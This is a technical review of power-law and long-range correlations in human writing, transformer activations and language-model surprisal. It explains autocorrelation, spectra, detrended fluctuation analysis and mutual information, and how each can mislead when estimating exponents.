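# Power laws and long-range correlations in transformer activations and generated text

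## What a long-range correlation is, in a text and in a network

A long-range correlation is a statistical dependence between distant parts of a sequence that weakens so slowly with distance that no particular length marks its end. Human writing has such correlations. The words on one page of a novel, for example, carry a little information about the words many pages later. A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that learns from human writing to predict what comes next in a text. Researchers have asked whether the text these models generate also has long-range correlations, whether the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) have them, and what produces them. Part of the interest comes from physics, where such correlations appear in materials close to changing from one state to another, and part comes from neuroscience, where some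 researchers interpret similar statistics as a sign that the brain works near such a transition.

### One word in one novel

*Moby-Dick* has about 1.17 million characters, and the word "whale" occurs in it 1,096 times, or about once every 1,070 characters. Finding the word on one page makes it slightly more likely to appear ten pages later, because some stretches of the book are about whales and others are about something else. If the word were scattered at random, finding it on one page would not help predict whether it appears ten pages later.

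*On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) measures correlations between occurrences of a word at distances from about 120 to about 11,700 characters. The upper limit is six to ten pages, depending on the edition, so ten pages is about as far as the measurements reach. Over that range, the result implies that the dependence between one "whale" and another falls as the distance to the power −0.43, so 37% of it remains at ten times the distance. The word "from" is almost exactly as common in the book (1,085 occurrences), but its implied exponent is −0.85, so only 14% remains at ten times the distance.

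The difference has to do with subject matter, and it is not unique to *Moby-Dick*. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives the example of a book by Darwin in which the 143 occurrences of "islands" cluster in certain parts, while the 82 occurrences of "however" are spread fairly evenly.

### Turning a text into a series

Calculating a correlation requires numbers, and a text is a string of symbols, so every study first converts the text to numbers. The simplest way is to choose a property and write 1 for each character that has it and 0 for every other character. If the property is "vowel", "the whale" becomes 001000101. Altmann and colleagues built their series this way for vowels, single letters and whole words. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, replaced a text with its part-of-speech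 tags, using a set of 18, and then tracked one tag at a time, mostly the proper noun.

A third kind of series comes from a language model. Models work with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of four to five characters per token for the models used, one of which has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training for next-token prediction adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

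The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Running a document through a model yields one surprisal value per token. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) took these values from Google's PaLM 2, rescaled them to have mean zero and variance one, and studied them as a time series.

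These series measure different things, so they need not share an exponent. A "whale" series tracks a topic, while a surprisal series tracks how hard the text is to predict after the model has used the information it extracted from the preceding tokens. Surprisal can be correlated over long distances simply because dense passages and easy passages both go on for a while, whatever their topic.

### Activations as a series

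Correlations can also be measured inside the network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. These new vectors are called activations. The activations from a single layer, taken token by token, form a time series with a vector at each step, where the text series had a single number.

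Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, define the autocorrelation of a layer as

c(τ) = E[φ(t−τ) · φ(t)],

where φ(t) is the activation at position t, τ is the lag (the distance in tokens), the dot is the ordinary dot product and E is an average over texts. They first subtract the mean activation and rescale so that the average squared length is 1, which makes c(0) equal to 1.

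Their definition extends a simple count of repeated tokens. If each token in the vocabulary has a vector with a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else, the dot product of two vectors is 1 when the tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. Its average at lag τ is therefore the probability that two tokens τ positions apart are the same. Subtracting the mean removes the repeats that token frequencies alone would produce. A transformer's layer 0 vectors, before any processing, give nearly the same curve as long as the vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many dimensions are.

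Higher layers encode more than the token itself. Cagnetta and Acevedo assume, as many interpretability researchers do, that a network represents features such as topics as directions in activation space. If so, c(τ) also reflects shared features. If every activation in a chapter has a component for "this is about whaling", activations a thousand tokens apart will resemble each other even where no word repeats. Such a topic is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that shapes the observed words. The layer-0 curve reflects the text alone, so any difference in a higher layer's curve comes from the model's processing.

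### Reading and generating

Researchers can take measurements while a model reads a text or while it generates one. When a model reads, the experimenter supplies a finished document, and at each position the model has the true preceding tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. The surprisal series of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and the activation series of Cagnetta and Acevedo come from reading. When a model generates text, it samples a token according to its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and predicts again from the extended text. Nakaishi and colleagues studied text generated this way.

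A model that predicts existing text well won't necessarily generate text with the same structure. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) notes that if a model's probabilities are accurate at every step, sampling from them should in theory reproduce the structure of the language. But training always supplies the correct previous tokens, while in generation the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Small errors can then lead to text unlike anything in the training data. So long-range correlations in a model's surprisal on Wikipedia articles are evidence about Wikipedia, as measured through the model, and don't show whether the model's own text would have them.

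Generation also has a control that reading lacks, the sampling temperature T. The network's raw output for each token a is a score z(a), and the probability of drawing that token is

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 the likelier one rises to 0.94, and at T = 2 it drops to 0.67. Low temperatures tend to give repetitive text and high temperatures incoherent text, which is why some physicists suspect a phase transition in between. On a fixed text the sampling temperature changes nothing in the activations, since the model draws no tokens.

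### Exponential and power-law decay

For a series of numbers x, the autocorrelation at lag τ is

C(τ) = ⟨x(t) x(t+τ)⟩ − ⟨x(t)⟩⟨x(t+τ)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all positions t. The second term is what chance would give. In the "whale" series, a positive C(τ) means that pairs of whales at distance τ are more common than the overall frequency of the word would lead one to expect.

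What matters here is the shape of the curve as τ grows. In exponential decay, C(τ) ∝ e^(−τ/ξ), and the number ξ, the correlation length, sets a definite range. This is the ordinary case for processes with short memory. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that a Markov process, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, can never produce a power law; apart from special cases such as strictly periodic sequences, its correlations die out exponentially. In power-law decay, C(τ) ∝ τ^(−γ), with a decay exponent γ and no built-in range. Here are the two side by side, with ξ = 10 and γ = 0.5:

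| Lag τ | Exponential, e^(−τ/10) | Power law, τ^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.032 |

At lag 10 the exponential is larger than the power law, and a study limited to short lags could hardly tell them apart. By lag 1,000 the exponential is practically zero. Doubling the lag multiplies this power law by 0.71 whether the starting lag is 10 or 10,000. Only power laws have this property, which physicists call scale invariance.

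By the usual definition, a power-law correlation is long-range only if the sum of C(τ) over all lags diverges, which happens when γ is at most 1. Altmann and colleagues follow this definition but consider only γ strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential in the table adds up to about 9.5 over all lags, while the power law adds up to about 19 over the first hundred lags and 199 over the first ten thousand, and keeps growing without limit. Long-range correlations also make averages converge slowly. Averaging over a window 100 times longer shrinks the random error tenfold if the values in a series are independent, but only about threefold if γ = 0.5. Real documents are finite, so the sum can diverge only for an idealised endless text, and in practice one can only say that a power law fits over some range of lags.

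Many studies use mutual information instead of autocorrelation. Mutual information is the number of bits that one symbol gives about another at a given distance. It suits text because it can be computed by counting how often symbols occur together, without converting them to numbers. Autocorrelation requires multiplication, and as Lin and Tegmark point out, one can't multiply "!" by "?". For weak dependence, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so its exponent is about twice as large, and exponents from the two methods need converting before they can be compared.

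Long-range correlations between letters are very faint. Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, computed the mutual information between letters in *Moby-Dick* and Grimm's tales. For distances of 25 to 1,000 letters, they fitted it with a power law of exponent 0.37 plus a constant for noise from the book's finite length. At 1,000 letters, the power-law part of the fit is only about a tenth of that constant.

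### The power spectrum and 1/f noise

The power spectrum S(f) contains the same information as the correlation function. Any series is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and S(f) gives the share of the series' variance that each frequency f contributes. A wave with a frequency of 1/1,000 per token takes 1,000 tokens to complete one cycle. If the values are independent, all frequencies contribute equally and the spectrum is flat, and the series is called white noise. The exponential correlation function with ξ = 10 gives a spectrum that flattens out for waves much longer than about 60 tokens, because values that far apart are almost uncorrelated.

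With long-range correlation the spectrum keeps rising towards low frequencies, as S(f) ∝ f^(−β). The spectral exponent is β = 1 − γ for γ between 0 and 1, so the power law in the table has β = 0.5, and its thousand-token swings are about three times as strong as its hundred-token swings. When β is close to 1 the series is called 1/f noise or pink noise. A third number, the Hurst exponent H, measures the same persistence and equals 1 − γ/2. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found H of about 0.70 for surprisal, which corresponds to γ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. That is long memory, but some way from 1/f noise. (The Greek letters are not standard: both they and Altmann and colleagues write β for the decay exponent that is γ here.)

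If a model keeps repeating the same twenty words, the spectrum of the text has sharp peaks at a frequency of 1/20 per word and at its multiples, whereas long-range correlation gives a smooth slope.

### Critical points

Physicists know power-law correlations best from magnets. A piece of iron contains many tiny magnets, called spins. Each spin tends to line up with its neighbours, but heat disturbs this alignment. When the iron is cold, most spins point the same way and the whole piece is magnetic. If it is heated past a temperature called the critical point, the spins point in all directions and the magnetism disappears. This change from order to disorder is a phase transition.

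How the correlation between two spins changes with distance depends on the magnet's state. In the hot magnet, it decays exponentially. In the cold one, it levels off, because even very distant spins share the common direction. It follows a power law only at the critical point. Lin and Tegmark plotted English, French, Bach and human DNA next to a standard model of a two-dimensional magnet at its critical point, and the curves look alike. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) stress in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that a critical point exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the change is somewhat smooth, and the evidence for a transition is that the change gets sharper as the system grows.

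Nakaishi and colleagues conjecture that language may be critical, poised between a repetitive phase and an incomprehensible one, because both language and critical systems show power laws. This is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is not a proof, because many things other than critical points also produce power laws. Muñoz (2017) lists several in *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in biology. The simplest is a random walk, in which a point steps left or right on the toss of a coin. The times it takes to return to its start follow a power law with exponent 3/2, even though the walk has no phase transition.

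Neuroscientists have already debated whether power laws are evidence of criticality. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of neurons far from any phase transition and found power laws in the size and duration of its bursts of activity, with exponents close to those others had taken as evidence of a critical brain. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random units. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023), a review by researchers who take the critical-brain idea seriously, therefore treats power laws as necessary but not sufficient for criticality. In a counterexample closer to language, Kühn and Rosenow generated sequences from a simple artificial grammar and found power-law correlations at every sampling temperature they tried, with no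 sign that any one temperature was special.

Besides a straight line on a logarithmic plot, a convincing case for criticality therefore needs a parameter that one can vary, different behaviour on either side of some value of that parameter, and a change that sharpens as the sequences get longer.

### Power laws that are about something else

Three other power laws turn up in the same literature, and none of them is a correlation along a sequence.

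Under Zipf's law, the best-known power law in text, the frequency of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank when words are ordered from most to least common. The law involves only how often words occur, so shuffling all the words of *Moby-Dick* leaves it intact but removes any correlation between one occurrence of "whale" and the next. Even random typing produces word frequencies that follow a power law, as Touboul and Destexhe recall. A model can therefore match Zipf's law without having any long memory.

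The second concerns the dimensions of an activation. Researchers collect activations from many positions, compute how their components vary together, and sort the resulting eigenvalues, which give the variance along each independent direction. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that this sorted list decays as a power law with an exponent below 1 that gradually increases across layers. Papers often call the list a "spectrum", which is easy to confuse with the power spectrum. The list has no time axis, so reordering the positions would leave every eigenvalue unchanged.

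Neural scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. They don't describe how anything varies with distance within a single text, but they do have a connection to long-range correlations. Cagnetta and Acevedo cite earlier work by Cagnetta and others that predicts the exponent for training data from two properties of the text: how quickly correlations between tokens decay with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. If that holds up generally, the slow decay of correlations in human writing helps to determine how much text a model needs to learn from. The scaling exponent and the correlation exponent would still be different quantities.

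## How the exponents are measured and how the measurements mislead

The direct way to find a decay exponent is to compute C(τ), plot it on logarithmic axes and measure the slope. Höll, Kiyono and Kantz (2018), in *Theoretical foundation of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis*, give two reasons why this works badly in practice. At large lags, the range that matters, the estimate fluctuates strongly around zero even when the true correlation is positive. A series with short memory and a steady drift can also show a false power law. Most studies therefore use detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA), the power spectrum or mutual information, each of which can mislead in different ways.

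### Detrended fluctuation analysis

DFA relies on how sums grow. If the values in a series are independent, the sum of s of them has a standard deviation proportional to √s. If high values tend to follow high values, the sum strays further. Kantelhardt, Koscielny-Bunde and colleagues, in *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Subtract the mean of the series from every value.
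2. Add up the results from the start, so that position i holds the running total. This new series is the profile.
3. Cut the profile into windows of s tokens.
4. In each window, fit a straight line by least squares and subtract it.
5. Average the squares of what remains over all windows and take the square root. Call the result F(s).
6. Repeat for many window sizes and plot log F(s) against log s. The slope is the DFA exponent α.

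The method is called DFA-1 if step 4 fits a straight line and DFA-2 if it fits a parabola. The exponent α is 0.5 when there are no correlations and larger when there are long-range correlations.

The fitted slope depends heavily on the range of window sizes. In a window of four points, the fitted line removes much of the fluctuation, so small windows give values of F that are too low and a slope that is too steep. For pure white noise and windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32, the expected DFA-1 slope is 0.56 instead of 0.5. Kantelhardt and colleagues correct for this by dividing F(s) by the same function computed on a shuffled copy of the data. Large windows are also a problem, because a short document contains very few of them. Maraun, Rust and Timmer (2004), in *Tempting long-memory*, suggest stopping at about a tenth of the length of the series, or 100 tokens for a 1,000-token document.

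### Fitting a spectrum

The squared amplitude of a series' Fourier transform at each frequency f is an estimate of its power spectrum S(f). The spectral exponent β is minus the slope of log S(f) against log f. At any single frequency, the estimate from one document has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. A longer document adds more frequencies but leaves the estimate at each one just as noisy. Averaging over neighbouring frequencies or over many documents before fitting the slope reduces this noise.

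The frequencies are also spaced unevenly on a logarithmic axis. A document of 1,000 tokens yields 500 frequencies, 450 of which have periods shorter than 20 tokens. A fit that weights every frequency equally therefore mostly describes the structure of phrases and sentences, while long-range correlation appears at low frequencies.

### Mutual information and its floor

Two-point mutual information at lag τ is

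I(τ) = Σ p(a,b) log₂[ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a,b) is the probability of finding symbol a at one position and b at a position τ later, and the sum runs over all pairs of symbols. In a finite sample, the counts behind these probabilities never match independence exactly, and any mismatch adds to I, so the estimate comes out above zero even for a shuffled text. Kühn and Rosenow put this floor at about

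(v − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

for v symbols and N samples. In their experiments, with 16 symbols and 20 million sampled strings, it was about 0.00001 bits. For 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and a book as long as *Moby-Dick*, the formula gives about 0.0004 bits. For a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, it would take about seven trillion pairs to bring the floor down to 0.001 bits, which is a good reason to work with letters or part-of-speech tags. These figures are rough, since the formula assumes independent samples and frequent enough counts, and neighbouring pairs in a book aren't independent.

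The floor makes memory look longer than it is. Suppose the true mutual information at lag τ is 0.01/τ bits and the floor is 0.0004 bits. Between lags 10 and 100, the measured curve drops from 0.0014 to 0.0005 bits, which gives an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the true value of 1. *L²M* (2025) accounts for the floor by fitting a power law plus an unknown constant, much as Ebeling and Pöschel did for letters in 1994. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) instead recomputes the curve with more and more data until it stops changing.

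Researchers have disagreed at least once over how to interpret a nearly flat curve. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found that mutual information between characters fell exponentially over the first ten characters and then almost levelled off. In one of the collections Lin and Tegmark used, the mutual information kept declining slowly after that, and the 2017 paper warns that one could mistake such a decline for a power law.

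### Converting one exponent into another

The conversions follow from the variance of a sum. Take a series with variance 1 and add up s consecutive values. Each value contributes its own variance, and there are s − τ pairs at distance τ, each of which counts twice:

Var(s) = s + 2 Σ (s − τ) C(τ), with τ running from 1 to s − 1.

If C(τ) falls as τ^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1, the sum on the right grows as s^(2−γ) and eventually becomes much larger than the first term. The standard deviation then grows as s^(1−γ/2), so the Hurst exponent H is 1 − γ/2. If the correlations have a finite sum, the variance eventually grows in proportion to s, and H is 0.5. With β = 1 − γ, as before, H is also (1 + β)/2, and the DFA slope α equals H. These relations hold for stationary series, whose statistics don't change along the series, and only for large lags, large windows and low frequencies.

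The mutual information exponent is about 2γ when correlations are weak. Kühn and Rosenow note that two binary symbols with equally likely values and a small correlation ρ share about ρ²/(2 ln 2) bits. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.007 bits and a correlation of 0.01 gives only 0.00007, so the curve quickly falls to its floor.

| Series | γ | β | H | DFA slope | Exponent of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
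| White noise | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Moderate long memory | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Strong long memory | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1/f noise | near 0 | 1 | near 1 | 1 | near 0 |
| Random walk | not defined | 2 | 0.5 for its steps | 1.5 | not defined |

Some of the conversions fail in the last row because a random walk isn't stationary. For series of this kind, Höll and colleagues give α = H + 1, where H describes the steps, so a DFA slope above 1 shouldn't be used in a formula for γ. The relation β = 2α − 1 still holds for a random walk, but any error in the DFA fit carries over to β. *Self-Organization Towards 1/f Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Chong and Feng, 2024) reports 1/f exponents for an older kind of language network, which it calculates in this way from DFA slopes on series of 500 words.

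### A short memory that looks long

Consider a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise:

x(t) = 0.8·x(t−1) + noise.

Its autocorrelation is 0.8^τ. About half is gone after three tokens and 99% after 21, so this is short memory by any definition, and the true H is 0.5. With the variance of x set to 1, the formula for a sum gives

Var(s) = 9s − 40(1 − 0.8^s).

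For large windows the term 9s dominates, and the standard deviation grows as √s, as it should. For small windows the other term still matters:

| Window s | Variance of the sum | Standard deviation | Slope since the previous window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.4 | 3.52 | |
| 8 | 38.7 | 6.22 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 105.1 | 10.25 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 248.0 | 15.75 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 536.0 | 23.15 | 0.56 |
| 128 | 1,112.0 | 33.35 | 0.53 |

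A straight line through the points from 4 to 32 on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.72 and accounts for 99.6% of the variation. Anyone who mistook the slope for a Hurst exponent would report γ = 0.56 and long memory. The slope is also close to the H of 0.70 that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found for surprisal. This similarity doesn't make their result an artefact, but an exponent is hard to interpret without knowing the range of windows used to fit it.

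DFA gives a different figure, and in this case a worse one. The series hardly changes within four tokens, so its profile is almost straight and the fitted line removes nearly all of it. Much more remains in a window of 32 tokens. The expected DFA-1 slope over the same four windows is about 1.18, so the series appears to scale more steeply than 1/f noise, whose slope is 1. Morariu, Buimaga-Iarinca and colleagues (2007), in *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis of Autoregressive Processes*, saw the same effect in simulations. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7 and series of 1,000 values, they measured a slope of 0.97 for windows of about 4 to 25, and close to 0.5 for larger ones. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens on GPT-2's activations.

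### What differencing does

Researchers sometimes analyse the change from one token to the next, y(t) = x(t) − x(t−1), instead of the series itself. This changes the spectrum in a known way. Subtracting a shifted copy from a wave of frequency f multiplies the wave by 1 − e^(−2πif), and so multiplies its power by

|1 − e^(−2πif)|² = 4·sin²(πf).

The factor is 4 for the fastest possible wave, which alternates from token to token, and about 0.004 for a wave with a period of 100 tokens. At low frequencies it is close to 4π²f², which adds 2 to the slope of the spectrum on logarithmic axes. Differenced white noise therefore has a spectrum with a slope of +2, although the original series was uncorrelated. If a series has β = 0.4, its spectrum has a slope of −0.4 before differencing and +1.6 after.

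Summing a series raises β by 2, and differencing lowers it by 2. The running total of white noise therefore has β = 2, so a steep spectrum can be a product of the preprocessing. Comparing two published exponents requires knowing whether each describes the values, their differences or their running total.

### Trends, offsets and collections of documents

A straight-line trend in the data becomes a parabola in the profile, which DFA-1 can't remove. Hu, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, derived a DFA-1 slope of 2 for a linear trend alone. When noise and an unrelated trend occur together, their squared fluctuations add, so the noise determines the slope in small windows and the trend determines it in large ones. In one simulation with anticorrelated noise, a trend that rose by one standard deviation of the noise over 4,096 steps dominated in windows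 longer than about 320 steps. DFA-2 removed the trend completely.

Surprisal probably has a trend of this kind, since a model usually predicts better as it gets more context over the course of a document. That trend is a curve, and Kantelhardt and colleagues found that DFA doesn't fully remove trends that aren't simple polynomials. They suggest repeating the analysis with higher-order curves in step 4. Slopes that reflect a real change in the correlations stay the same whatever the order, whereas slopes caused by a trend vary with it.

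What counts as a trend is less clear in text. Hu and colleagues distinguish external trends, such as the seasons in a temperature record, from trends produced by the system's own dynamics. A novel's slow drift from one subject to another is presumably the second kind, so removing it would remove part of what the study set out to measure.

A constant offset in each document can also look like long-range correlation. Documents may differ in their average level, perhaps because some are technical and some are not. If these differences make up 5% of the total variance and the researcher subtracts one overall mean, documents with no memory will show an autocorrelation of 0.05 at every lag within a document. If the documents instead have ordinary short memory, the autocorrelation falls quickly and then flattens, which can look like slow decay on logarithmic axes.

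Subtracting each document's mean removes the plateau, but it also removes real correlation. If C(τ) is τ^(−0.5) and documents are 1,000 tokens long, the mean of a document has a variance of about 0.08. The measured correlation drops by roughly that much and crosses zero around lag 150, where the true correlation is still about 0.08. DFA avoids the choice as long as each window stays within one document, because a constant offset is a straight line in the profile and step 4 removes it. Joining documents end to end creates jumps that DFA doesn't remove, and *Effect of nonstationarities on detrended fluctuation analysis* points out that non-stationarity can change the slope from one range of windows to another.

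Such offsets may contribute to some of the slowest decays on record. Scheibner and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.12 to the mutual information between characters in C4, a large collection of web text, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. At that rate, 58% of the information remains when the distance grows a hundredfold. Web pages differ in their typical characters, which would add a constant amount to the mutual information at every distance. It is hard to tell from the curve alone how much of the measured information comes from these differences.

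Unusual passages can also dominate the correlations measured across a collection. Lin and Tegmark say that poems appear to supply most of the long-range information in their French sample, and that html-like syntax appears to do so in their Wikipedia sample. *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019) found that mutual information in the training set of a text dataset followed a power law with exponent 0.3 at distances of about 50 to 1,000 characters. The validation set had much more mutual information and did not follow a power law.

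An exponent measured from a single document is uncertain because the document contains few independent long stretches. Averaging over many documents gives a steadier estimate, but the average may not match any individual document. For example, if correlations decay exponentially in every document, with a correlation length of 10 tokens in some, 100 in others and 1,000 in the rest, their average decays much more slowly and can resemble a power law.

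### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A single series can also appear to have long memory when it is a sum of short-memory processes. Maraun and colleagues added together three such processes, with time constants of 3, 21 and about 500 steps. With 70,492 values, DFA could not distinguish the sum at large windows from long memory with H = 0.6. The slope stayed nearly constant from windows of about 600 to about 6,000, a factor of ten. It visibly settled at 0.5 only when the series had a million values. The autocorrelation also followed an approximate power law, but between lags of 1 and at most 1,000, so the range of windows that fits a power law in DFA can't be taken as the range of lags that fits one in C(τ).

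A few overlapping exponentials can fairly easily imitate a power law over one decade, and text seems likely to produce them because phrases, paragraphs and chapters each have a typical length. Each further decade needs another exponential with the right strength and length, and at some point the power law becomes the simpler description. A fit over less than two decades is therefore weak evidence for a power law. The windows from 4 to 32 cover 0.9 of a decade.

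Maraun and colleagues recommend computing the slope separately in many narrow ranges of window size and checking whether it stays constant. In the table for the short-memory series, the slope falls from 0.82 to 0.53, and a single line fitted to all the points would hide this decline. A high R² does not rule out curvature. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes data on interconnected blogs for which a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes had an R² of 0.90, although the plot was visibly curved and a log-normal distribution fitted far better.

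*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard work on this, shows that fitting a line by least squares can give badly wrong exponents and doesn't indicate whether a power law holds at all. Its procedure estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, tests whether the data could plausibly come from the fitted power law, and compares that fit with rival distributions using likelihood ratios. The procedure applies directly to word frequencies or the sizes of bursts of activity, but not to a correlation curve, because the curve's points are averages over the same tokens rather than independent observations, so their errors are correlated.

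The comparison with alternative models is still worth adopting, and some studies of text do make it. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* fitted the mutual information between part-of-speech tags with a power law and with an exponential, and obtained reduced chi-squared values of 0.26 for the power law and 0.98 for the exponential. The power law fits better, but a correct model should give a value of about 1, so the exponential isn't ruled out if the error bars are right. Kühn and Rosenow made a similar comparison on their artificial grammar and found a smaller error for the power law at every temperature. However, a single exponential is easy to outperform, and the example from Maraun and colleagues suggests testing against a sum of two or three.

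### What each control removes

Shuffling all the words of a text is a good test of the measuring procedure, because it should bring the DFA slope down to 0.5 and the mutual information down to its floor. If a shuffled text still gives a slope of 0.56, the excess comes from the method. But shuffling destroys short-range and long-range correlations alike, so an effect that disappears after shuffling shows only that order matters. The series with coefficient 0.8, for example, differs clearly from its shuffled copy even though it has no long-range correlation.

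Shuffling larger units is more informative. Reordering whole sentences keeps the grammar inside them but disrupts the discourse across them. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) found that this reordering lowers the DFA exponent substantially. Researchers can also shuffle blocks of any length. If shuffling blocks of 200 tokens doesn't change the slope at windows of 1,000 tokens, correlations beyond 200 tokens weren't responsible for that slope.

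Phase randomisation, a method from physics, does something else entirely. It takes the Fourier transform of a series, keeps the amplitude of every wave, gives each wave a random starting point and transforms back. According to *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, the result has exactly the same sample power spectrum as the original. It therefore has the same β and, apart from effects at the two ends, the same autocorrelation. As *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) points out, autocorrelation can't serve as the test statistic here, because the method preserves it on purpose. Phase randomisation can show whether some other property, such as sudden bursts or shifting synchrony between channels, goes beyond what the spectrum alone would produce. (For synchrony, the channels need independent random phases if the control is to remove the links between them.)

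The most direct control for long memory is a fitted short-memory model. One fits the model to the data, uses it to generate many series of the same length, and analyses them with the same windows. If the exponent measured from the real data lies within the simulated range, the data don't establish long memory. Maraun and colleagues add that some short-memory model will always fit a finite series, so the useful question is how complicated that model has to be. Another approach is to fit both kinds of memory at once with an ARFIMA model, which has one parameter for long memory and separate ones for short memory, whereas a DFA slope mixes the two. *Persistent and anti-persistent stride-to-stride fluctuations* (2026) uses ARFIMA models to study human walking.

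## Long-range correlations in human text and their causes

Researchers have reported long-range correlations in novels, plays, scientific prose, computer code and web pages. They agree less on how fast the correlations decay and why they occur.

### Books as letters and as words

A year after Ebeling and Pöschel published their mutual information curves for letters, Ebeling and Neiman (1995) measured the same kind of correlation using symbol counts. According to *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, they counted how often each of 32 symbols (letters, the space and some punctuation) occurred in a window of t characters, then added up the variances of the 32 counts. Without correlations, this total grows in proportion to t. It grew as t^1.70 in a German Bible of more than four million characters, as t^1.18 in Grimm's tales and as t^1.24 in *Moby-Dick*. The power is 2 − γ, where γ is the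 decay exponent of the correlations, so γ is 0.30, 0.83 and 0.76 respectively. When they put the sentences in random order, the growth fell to about t^1.

Montemurro and Pury (2002), in *Long-range fractal correlations in literary corpora*, objected to working with letters because spelling has little to do with what a text communicates. They replaced every word with its frequency rank, with 1 for the most common word, and then applied Harold Hurst's rescaled-range analysis. For each window of s values, this method subtracts the mean, computes the running total, and divides the range of that total by the standard deviation of the values. The result, averaged over windows, grows as s^H.

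H was 0.69 for 36 plays by Shakespeare, 0.74 for 56 books by Dickens and 0.75 for 11 books by Darwin. The Shakespeare fit covers windows from about 27 to 55,000 words, which is more than three orders of magnitude and a much wider range than in most studies. Shuffling the sentences lowered H to 0.57 or 0.58 in all three collections. Shuffling every word of Shakespeare and Dickens gave 0.52, so the method itself seems to add about 0.02. Removing the 100 most common words and all words ranked below 2,000 in frequency left H between 0.66 and 0.68, so the correlations don't depend on words like "the" or on very rare words. However, each collection joins many separate works, and differences between them may have raised H somewhat.

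*Quantifying origin and character of long-range correlations in narrative texts* (2014) argues that grammar can't be the main source of long-range correlations, since reordering the sentences removes most of the effect. It proposes looking at the alternation of long and short sentences, which sets a rhythm for the reader. Most other explanations involve subject matter or how a document is organised.

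### Web pages and surprisal

The web provides far more text than any single author. Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters in C4 and English Wikipedia, using a 93-character alphabet. With around a billion samples, the noise floor should be on the order of 0.00001 bits. The strong correlations disappear within 5 to 10 characters, but a weak remainder extends to thousands. In C4, this remainder has an exponent of about 0.12, which implies a γ of only 0.06, close to 1/f noise.

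That figure is based on unusually long web pages, because Scheibner and colleagues left out every C4 page shorter than 37,000 characters. In Wikipedia, where they used segments of 5,000 characters, the mutual information is lower and seems to fall more steeply beyond about 1,000 characters.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied surprisal in the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text. They kept documents longer than 4,000 tokens, used the first 2,000 tokens of each, and compared the eight kinds of text with more than 1,000 such documents. Rescaled-range analysis gave a median H of 0.70 ± 0.09. They also measured how the standard deviation of a sum of surprisals grows with the number of tokens in the sum, which gives a second exponent:

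| Text | H from rescaled range | Growth exponent of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Web pages (PileCC) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Web pages (OpenWeb) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Legal texts | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Medical papers | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 0.50 | 0.28 |

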